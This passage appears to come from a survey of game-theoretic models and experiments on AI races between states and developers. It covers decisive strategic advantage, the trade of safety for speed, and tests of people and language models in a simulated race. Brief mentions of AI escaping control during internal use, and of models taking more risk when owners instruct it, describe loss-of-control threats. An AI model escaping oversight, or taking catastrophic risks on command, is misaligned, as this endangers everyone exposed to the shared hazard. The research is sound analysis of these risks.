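If growth did accelerate with size, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Trade makes this harder, because countries that traded freely with each other would grow as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries did this, they would grow faster than it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

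A leader in AI might reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (The US share is already a quarter, so it can't increase eightfold, but the United States produces a third as much as the rest of the world, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives a share of about 73 per cent.) Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

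But no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would lose access to Dutch chip-making machines, and its output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks a country might accept that loss if its economy could soon double every year, since it would recover quickly and then dominate. Just threatening to stop trading could also win it a trade deal that preserved its lead.

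The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that rivals can copy a leader's technology instead of having to discover it themselves. They can train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, recruit its staff and take apart its robots. The leader's own companies would also help spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, and the new robots would be built in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many of these profitable sales. Forethought thinks this is most likely if a small group has seized power or if an alliance wants to keep authoritarian rivals behind.

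A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so if a country's AI were making years of progress in a few months, imitators might always be learning outdated methods. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. That condition is hard to meet, because rivals who saw a small country growing this fast would have the motive for preventive war described in the previous section, and they would have most of the world's ships and missiles.

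Members of the leading bloc would also have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal actors cut off the other 49 and outgrew them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of being excluded next might deter the 51 from cutting off anyone, just as it discourages the strong from robbing the weak. Forethought doubts that this fear would be enough. A shared ideology could hold the members together. A single country would not have this problem, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

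In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled how a leader and a follower develop when better technology leads to wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. He ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, imitation and the slow pace of investment closed the gap. In others, the feedback turned a modest lead into extreme dominance. Self-improving AI could produce that dominance, but so could learning from use and reinvesting profits without it. The model leaves out misuse and loss of control, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so the results show what is possible, not how likely it is.

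Sytsma also finds that a follower can do much more to avoid being dominated while the gap is small. This gives a government that is falling behind equal reason to invest early and to begin sabotage early.

Actors can fight harder now when winning could give them a lasting lead. Eggert and colleagues find that patient actors put less effort into taking things from each other, but their model gives each actor the same labour or time in every period, so losing never weakens an actor in later contests. They also discuss a model by Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos in which winnings add to an actor's future resources, and concern for the future can make actors fight harder. Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, find something similar when the holder of power gains an advantage in the next struggle, for instance by controlling the army and police. Fighting may then intensify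 as the sides become less equal, because the winner expects to keep winning.

With many contenders, a small group may end up ruling instead of one winner. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models families that compete over generations by accumulating power, which improves their chances in later conflicts. In the model, if nothing restrains the competition in a large society, a few end up holding the power and resources.

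### The case against a decisive advantage

Economic growth doesn't automatically produce an unbeatable army. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead may not be decisive. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt, based on the history of earlier technologies, that an AI lead would quickly become military dominance. On this view, winning wars still depends on having large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics may be too slow for a leader to build them before others catch up.

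Getting far enough ahead may also be difficult. If each improvement takes more data and computing power than the last, the leader needs more of both for its next step than the rivals behind it need for theirs. Rivals can reduce what they need further by training their own systems on the answers the leader's system gives. But an AI that discovers more efficient ways to train its successor may give its owner a new lead before rivals have closed the first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether this effect would outweigh the rivals' advantages.

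A rival can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, whose highest level would stop the best-equipped states. They doubt that companies could reach level four or five within a few months. Theft would make it hard for any leader to keep a large advantage in capability, but it wouldn't give the thief any chips. If the leader could run ten million copies of a model and the thief only one million, the leader could still put ten times as much effort into a fight. The leader would then win about three-quarters of the time with a decisiveness of 0.5, and almost always with a decisiveness of 2.

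Sabotage could stop a leader more directly. Hirshleifer observes in *The Dark Side of the Force* that a runner can win a race by running faster or by tripping an opponent. Data centres are large, fixed targets, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a missile strike or a successful act of sabotage could halt work at one almost immediately. They expect states that fear being subjugated to consider both.

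This is strong evidence that a leader couldn't count on a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show that the race would end safely. If rivals can prevent one actor from dominating only by stealing its models or bombing its data centres, their efforts could start a catastrophic war. The arguments about theft and sabotage also depend on the leader's vulnerability, which it would try to reduce. It could improve its security, spread its computing over many sites or build underground. The company in the opening case might begin with no chance of a decisive advantage and acquire one by protecting itself, and each improvement in its defences might alarm the other four.

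### Races without a winner

Competition could also do lasting harm while the rivals remain evenly matched. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a 2025 talk, "Can Goodness Compete?", in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone could keep up with "locusts", actors that want to use every resource to replicate as fast as possible. They want resources for no other purpose, so nothing distracts them from expanding.

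Suppose two actors start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its income on its people's comfort and grows by 8 per cent. The first would take about 125 years to become ten times as large as the second. If AI raised those rates to 100 and 80 per cent, it would take about 22 years. Obedient AI systems don't prevent this, because an owner who cared only about growth could order them to pursue nothing else. Investors might also reward a company for putting growth ahead of almost everything else.

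This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states that waste money on weapons would both gain from an agreement to stop, however hard it is to enforce. A locust would lose by such an agreement because it wants expansion for its own sake. But other actors could copy most of its behaviour. A state that cared about human welfare could reinvest nearly everything now and spend the proceeds later. It would fall behind only because people need food, shelter and protection every day, and because a decent government would refuse some effective methods of growth.

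At the same workshop, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Dafoe arguing that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states have an equilibrium that maintains their citizens' welfare. Two states may be able to watch each other and both avoid sacrificing their citizens for growth, but among a hundred states, one that made that sacrifice could put pressure on all the others.

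Biology gives some reason to think that contests for power need not end with one winner. Thousands of species of plankton coexist in the oceans, even though they compete intensely for light and nutrients. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing in eating it, infecting it or using what it leaves behind. Competition also helped to produce human friendship, fairness and anger at cheats, because groups whose members could trust each other did better than others. AI-empowered actors that dealt with each other repeatedly might develop similar habits for the same reason, and would then ally against an actor that cheated everyone.

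Those habits tend to develop among creatures that are roughly equal in strength, remember who cheated them and have something to gain from each other. A wide gap in power removes the equality, and automation can remove the gains. The five actors in the opening case might therefore learn from competition to keep their promises to one another, but competition would give them no reason to do the same for a small country that could neither help nor harm them.

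## How competition among AI developers trades safety for speed

In the contests described so far, the machines do what their owners want. Developers who are still building the technology may also lose control of it. Careful testing takes time and computing power that a developer could spend on getting ahead. If it skips the tests and its system causes a disaster, its rivals and everyone else suffer too. This is a shared hazard, a risk that one actor's speed creates and all actors bear. Researchers use most formal models of AI races to study how much of this risk developers will accept to win.

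### Cutting corners to finish first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes how it works. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the best performance builds the AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to that team's level of safety. Otherwise, a disaster ruins every team.

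Suppose teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With three teams it is 67 per cent, and with five it is 80 per cent. A team benefits from making its AI safe only if it wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join, but a little extra speed improves its chances by as much as it would with fewer teams.

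Once two teams know each other's capabilities, a team that is 0.3 behind has nothing to lose and will give up all safety to catch up, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3 if it is to stay ahead. If the teams are level, both drop their safety to zero. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The risk is lower when the teams are less hostile to each other. If the loser would still get half the benefit of a rival's safe AI, the team that is behind has less reason to give up safety, and a leader who is 0.3 ahead can keep its safety at 0.6.

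Emery and colleagues object that in this model the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory. When they give luck a larger role, they find that knowing rivals' capabilities often makes the race safer. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that don't know where they stand keep taking risks in case the race is close. Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when a small lead nearly settles the outcome.

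They also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the race becomes riskier, because the losers tend to be lagging teams that have skimped most on safety. Each team also has a reason to leave safety precautions to the others.

### Whether more developers make the race riskier

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but its AGI is also more likely to bring doom. They find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

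They also find a critical number of firms above which the race continues even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains 10 if the AGI is safe, every firm loses 20 if it causes doom, and the chance of doom is 40 per cent. Building AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm without rivals would not build it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −0.4 × 20 = −8, so it would rather build AGI itself, as would its rivals. Wioletta Dziuda, of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate" because doom would reach them in any case. Her colleague Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why companies ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of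 the pressure to keep up.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make doom more likely. Below it, firms may use the resources partly to make their systems safer, so restricting access to chips could do harm.

A year earlier, one of the three had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. If no catastrophe occurs, the developers compete for a prize under the ratio formula from the previous section. The risk depends only on the loosest developer, so a stricter one gives up power without making anyone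 safer, and all of them end up equally loose. How loose they end up depends on the most reckless developer, the one that cares most about winning compared with surviving.

Suppose that decisiveness is 1. A developer that loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, but by only 0.09 points against nine. A catastrophe would be just as bad for it in either case, so a developer with more rivals has less reason to take the risk. Under Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of developers as long as each would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning.

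The two results concern different kinds of change. In the later model, more firms share a fixed pool of resources, as they would if a government broke up a large company. In the earlier one, each newcomer brings its own product, and the only drawback of caution is lost power. Even in that model, a newcomer can make the race more dangerous if it cares far more about winning than the existing developers do, because everyone would then match its looser restrictions. If it is only slightly more reckless than they are, its entry can still make the race safer overall.

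### How much time a race might save, and at what risk

Gan (2026) estimates the loss of time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. The hazard rises as models become more capable and as they improve faster, but falls as safety knowledge builds up.

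A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a valuable company and one also wins commercial leadership. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival to leadership by 2.5.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
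| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets one share for every developer, chosen to maximize their combined value. After 69 months, even a share of 0.06 per cent allows a good deal of research, because Gan assumes that available computing power doubles every six months and so grows nearly 3,000-fold over that time.

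The racers go so much faster because each developer demands a far larger cut in risk before it will accept a delay than the group would. For the three developers together, a month's delay only postpones their earnings, a loss Gan puts at 0.25 per cent a month. They should therefore wait another month if that lowers the total hazard of the takeoff by at least 0.0025 (a hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe). A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. Waiting also loses it ground in the contest for the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 0.075. It will accept a month's delay only if this removes about 0.0825 of hazard, 33 times as much as the group requires.

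The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that the common rule would remove, or about 91 per cent. If each developer first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent with the contest still running, and the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 per cent. That average drops to 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, so the contest explains most of the gap only when the race is very dangerous.

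Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The model therefore shows how a coordinated takeoff would differ from a race with these inputs, but doesn't predict that a race would last 18 months. It also leaves out income from customers, although real developers would lose sales by moving nearly all their computing power into research.

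The value of going slowly also depends on what safety researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's calibration developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

Dziuda and her co-authors expect that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. This looks like a weak remedy on Gan's numbers. When one of the three developers cuts its share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. If the prize were smaller relative to the value of the companies, rivals could even respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

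Audits don't slow the race either. If every developer had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racers would put the remaining 75 per cent into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common speed limit, it would be 4 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord, which has audits but no speed limit. On this reasoning, the accord could make development safer, but each developer would still gain as much from speeding up.

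In the model, complete openness would slow the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would raise the hazard of the technology they all shared. The developers would then choose the same pace as if they had coordinated, without a rule requiring it. Gan concedes that real publication comes with delays, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals. The model also leaves out malicious use of the published findings, because the only catastrophe it includes is a loss of control.

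### When self-interest slows the race

The developers in these models choose a speed once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from a standstill to full speed. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises steadily, though more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a shared risk of a catastrophe that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both firms gain if they advance together.

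Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the hazard. Suppose a firm at full speed makes its own profits grow at 40 per cent a year and its rival's shrink at 20 per cent a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20 per cent a year. If both slow to the speed of safety work, their profits grow at 10 per cent. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 10 per cent a year.

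A firm needs a stronger reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. If the firm is ahead, advancing only as fast as safety does halves its growth from 40 to 20 per cent without slowing the rival. It still gains by keeping to that pace for a while if the hazard is above 20 per cent a year, because while it leads, its own speed determines how dangerous the frontier is.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | What can last between firms that start level at the threshold |
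|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle row, the firms are in something like the assurance game from the first section. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. One way to sustain it is for each firm to pace as long as the other does and to race forever once the other stops. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, since firms then give up less growth to keep to the speed of that research. Starting early also helps, because if the frontier is already far above the threshold, a leader may do better by racing on than by waiting for safety to catch up.

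Secrecy weakens this arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's models only on release, some time after they are built. A firm that breaks away can build a lead before its rival notices, and keep it once both are racing. In the example, if firms discount future profits by 25 per cent a year and the hazard is 15 per cent a year, pacing can survive a delay of up to about four years. With the same discount rate and a hazard of 11 per cent, pacing fails once the delay exceeds about eight months.

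Firms could shorten the delay by giving access to outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. But the calculation leaves out any harm from a model before its release. If AI can escape control while a company is still using it internally, secrecy also keeps outsiders from seeing that danger.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), explores what happens when firms distrust each other. It assumes that a firm that stops developing can never start again, and that only further progress is dangerous. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends before disaster is certain, provided that the hazard eventually outweighs the profit from going further. A firm can then stop, knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may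 keep racing until disaster strikes.

In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, but if both wait, neither provides that proof. Even faster detection can solve the problem, because a firm that stops then loses very little before its rival follows.

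In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The result depends on the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the technology can be built. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner's advantage is complete. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states equally.

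The calculation in the first section assumed evenly matched states, but a gap between them can lead to a different outcome. In the table, the leading state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both choose the same policy, and the other assumptions are unchanged.

| Cost of losing control (victory = 1) | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
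| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome "Preemption" when both must race, "Trust" when they may either race or pause, and "Safe Harmony" when both pause. In the lopsided case, "Subversion", the leader already expects to win, so it has little to gain from taking risks. But if it pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. More trust wouldn't help here, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

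In the model, greater uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the minimum cost at which two equal states can agree to pause from about 1.6 to 0.8, and the minimum cost at which each pauses regardless of what the other does from about 8.9 to 2.2. The chance of losing control also matters a great deal, and the 15 per cent figure used for it is a judgement based on surveys of researchers.

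### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is partly about whether a developer can respond to what its rivals do. Suppose the two states in the first section's prisoner's dilemma play every year and punish cheating by racing forever. A state that cheats gets 7 a year instead of 6 until the other notices, and 5 a year after that. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, cheating leaves a state worse off if the other notices within six years, but better off if noticing takes seven.

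Gan, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rules out such punishment by having developers choose only once, so both papers find more need for outside rules. Gan acknowledges that strategies which respond to rivals could change the results. Real developers revise their plans all the time, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but developers see only part of what their rivals are doing.

This also helps explain the conflicting results about information. In the 2016 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single decision. If the race is close, they learn only that they could win it by giving up a little safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond. An inspection that confirmed a rival's restraint could therefore ease a race, while a leaked test score showing that the rival was close behind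 might intensify it.

The models also differ over how much danger a developer removes by holding back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may remove none. Suppose that deploying AGI now has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whoever deploys it, and that the first to deploy gains 10 if all goes well. In a disaster, each side would lose *D*. The expected value of deploying first is then 8 − 0.2*D*, and that of coming second is −0.2*D*. Going first is better by 8 however large *D* is, so on this view even a frightening accident would not stop the race. Tan calls the conditions under which both sides deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

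The shared cost *D* cancels out only if the rival deploys anyway. If nobody deploys, each side gets 0, and deploying is a mistake once *D* exceeds 40. This is why Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough shared cost makes cooperation stable. Tan replies that their game describes the decision before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. But developers who are already racing can still slow down if they can see each other doing so. Tan's argument is strongest near the end of a race, when a single deployment might settle it before anyone could respond.

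In Tan's example, a penalty that fell only on the deploying side would not cancel out. Bueno de Mesquita's firms face a less extreme version of the same problem, since each can make its own AGI safer but can't prevent a rival's from causing doom. Gan's developers can remove the part of the hazard that comes from their own research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is ahead controls the whole hazard, so it has the strongest reason to slow down.

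A disaster would hurt all of these developers, but they may not count the harm to everyone else. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about their lost profits, and Gan's developers care only about the value of their companies. A company can't lose more than its entire value, even if the disaster kills billions of people who own no shares in it. In the numerical example, two such firms would race at a hazard of 9 per cent a year, or a 59 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took wider losses into account. If they don't, self-interest may restrain them only at levels of danger that almost everyone else would find intolerable.

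The firms in these models know how large the hazard is, but real developers have to guess and may also disagree. If one firm in the example believed the hazard was 5 per cent a year and the other believed it was 25 per cent, the first would prefer racing to a pacing agreement, even one it fully trusted. Once it had pulled ahead, it would set the level of danger for both, and the second firm could no longer reduce that danger by slowing down.

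## How people, AI models and companies behave in these races

In formal models, developers know their payoffs and choose whatever serves them best. Real players may be more or less careful than that. Two experiments have tested how people and AI models behave in a simple race. In 2026, many of the people in the real AI race said they wanted it to slow down.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and put them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1.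 Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

Only a winner, or a player who tied, risked a setback for playing Unsafe. A setback wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. Its probability was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser kept its small earnings however often it had played Unsafe.

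The table shows what each player can expect from a race of nine rounds if both stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

The 10 per cent group faces no dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. In the other groups, a player limited to these two strategies is in an assurance game, where the better choice is to match the rival's strategy.

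But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, that move carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raised the expected result from 59 to 99. The rules therefore made an occasional Unsafe move tempting in every group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in May 2024, before they collected data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected Unsafe play to depend on people's attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles. The results supported neither prediction. People played Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group, and their choice of gamble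 did not predict how they raced.

The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, which played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups also differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

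### Copying a rival and falling behind

A later search for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people produced the finding in the paper's title. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play Unsafe just after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 for a player who had just played Safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

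The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full regressions (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the prediction in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model that a team gives up safety to catch up.

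Patterns that researchers find by searching are weaker evidence than predictions they registered in advance, because the more patterns they test, the more likely they are to find one by chance. If there is no real effect, a single test at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, and twenty independent tests have a 64 per cent chance of at least one. A new experiment whose main registered prediction concerned the rival's last move would be a much stronger test.

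Players may also copy each other less than it appears. Some pairs may contain two reckless players, so Unsafe moves would tend to follow Unsafe moves even if neither player reacted to the other. The researchers' preregistered analysis allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the association with the rival's last move is less than half as strong and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057).

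Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. People playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe often, since it paid more in every round. Measuring the effect of competition would require a group of participants who develop the same technology without a rival.

Each player's risky choices also endangered only that player, so someone who chose Safe throughout could not suffer a setback. In a race with a shared hazard, a careful developer can still die in a disaster caused by a careless one. People might then hold back because they would be endangering others, or they might reason that caution can't save them and try to win. The experiment can't distinguish between these reactions, and with a maximum bonus of £5, it can't show how anyone would act when millions of lives were at stake.

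If people do copy their rivals, this could help keep a race safe, because copying rewards restraint as well as punishing recklessness. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a safe pace only because each responds to what the other does. But copying also spreads mistakes. If two players who always copy each other's last move are both playing Safe and one plays Unsafe by accident, they will then take turns playing Unsafe.

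Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which successful strategies spread. The population contains players who always choose Safe, players who always choose Unsafe, and two kinds of copier, one that opens with Safe and one that opens with Unsafe. When successful strategies have a strong advantage, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 per cent and almost none at 90 per cent. The participants showed no such drop, and the model came close to their behaviour only when the researchers weakened that advantage and made players switch strategy at random more often.

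### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, both researchers and a larger team published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same game. Most of the models were small, cheap versions. Each model raced against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared 60 records of play from each model, 420 in all, with records from 340 people.

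Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table gives rates for whole races at each level of risk. Each model's figures are based on only ten races per level, and the human figures leave out the first round.

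| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models barely changed their play. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, playing Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is close to the strategy that would maximise two players' joint payoff, since always playing Unsafe gives both a slightly higher payoff at 10 per cent risk and a far lower one at 90. But Claude's opponent was a copy of itself, which could be expected to behave the same way, so the result doesn't show how Claude would treat a rival built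 by another company.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move. The rival's last move carried nearly half of the weight in the program's predictions for people, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, although the program predicted human choices only slightly better than chance. The models' play was also less varied than people's, which is not very surprising because the researchers were comparing hundreds of different people with repeated runs of the same model.

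It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. Its behaviour also depended on the story in the prompt, even when the rules were identical. It never played Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time with other stories. A stronger model would probably do better on such a test, but if changing the story can change how often a model plays Safe, its record of Safe choices is weak evidence that it is cautious.

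Instructions about risk also had a strong effect. The researchers told the models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from very cautious to risk-loving. Going from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the seven models tested, two of which were not in the main comparison. By contrast, people's own attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. An obedient AI system may therefore bring little caution of its own to a race, and will probably take risks if its owner tells it to.

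Results from races with three to five players did not clearly show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. The researchers ran 180 of these races, with 6,120 decisions in total, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's rate of playing Unsafe rose or fell steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe far more often in these larger races than in the two-player races, but the researchers did not run a matched two-player version that would show why.

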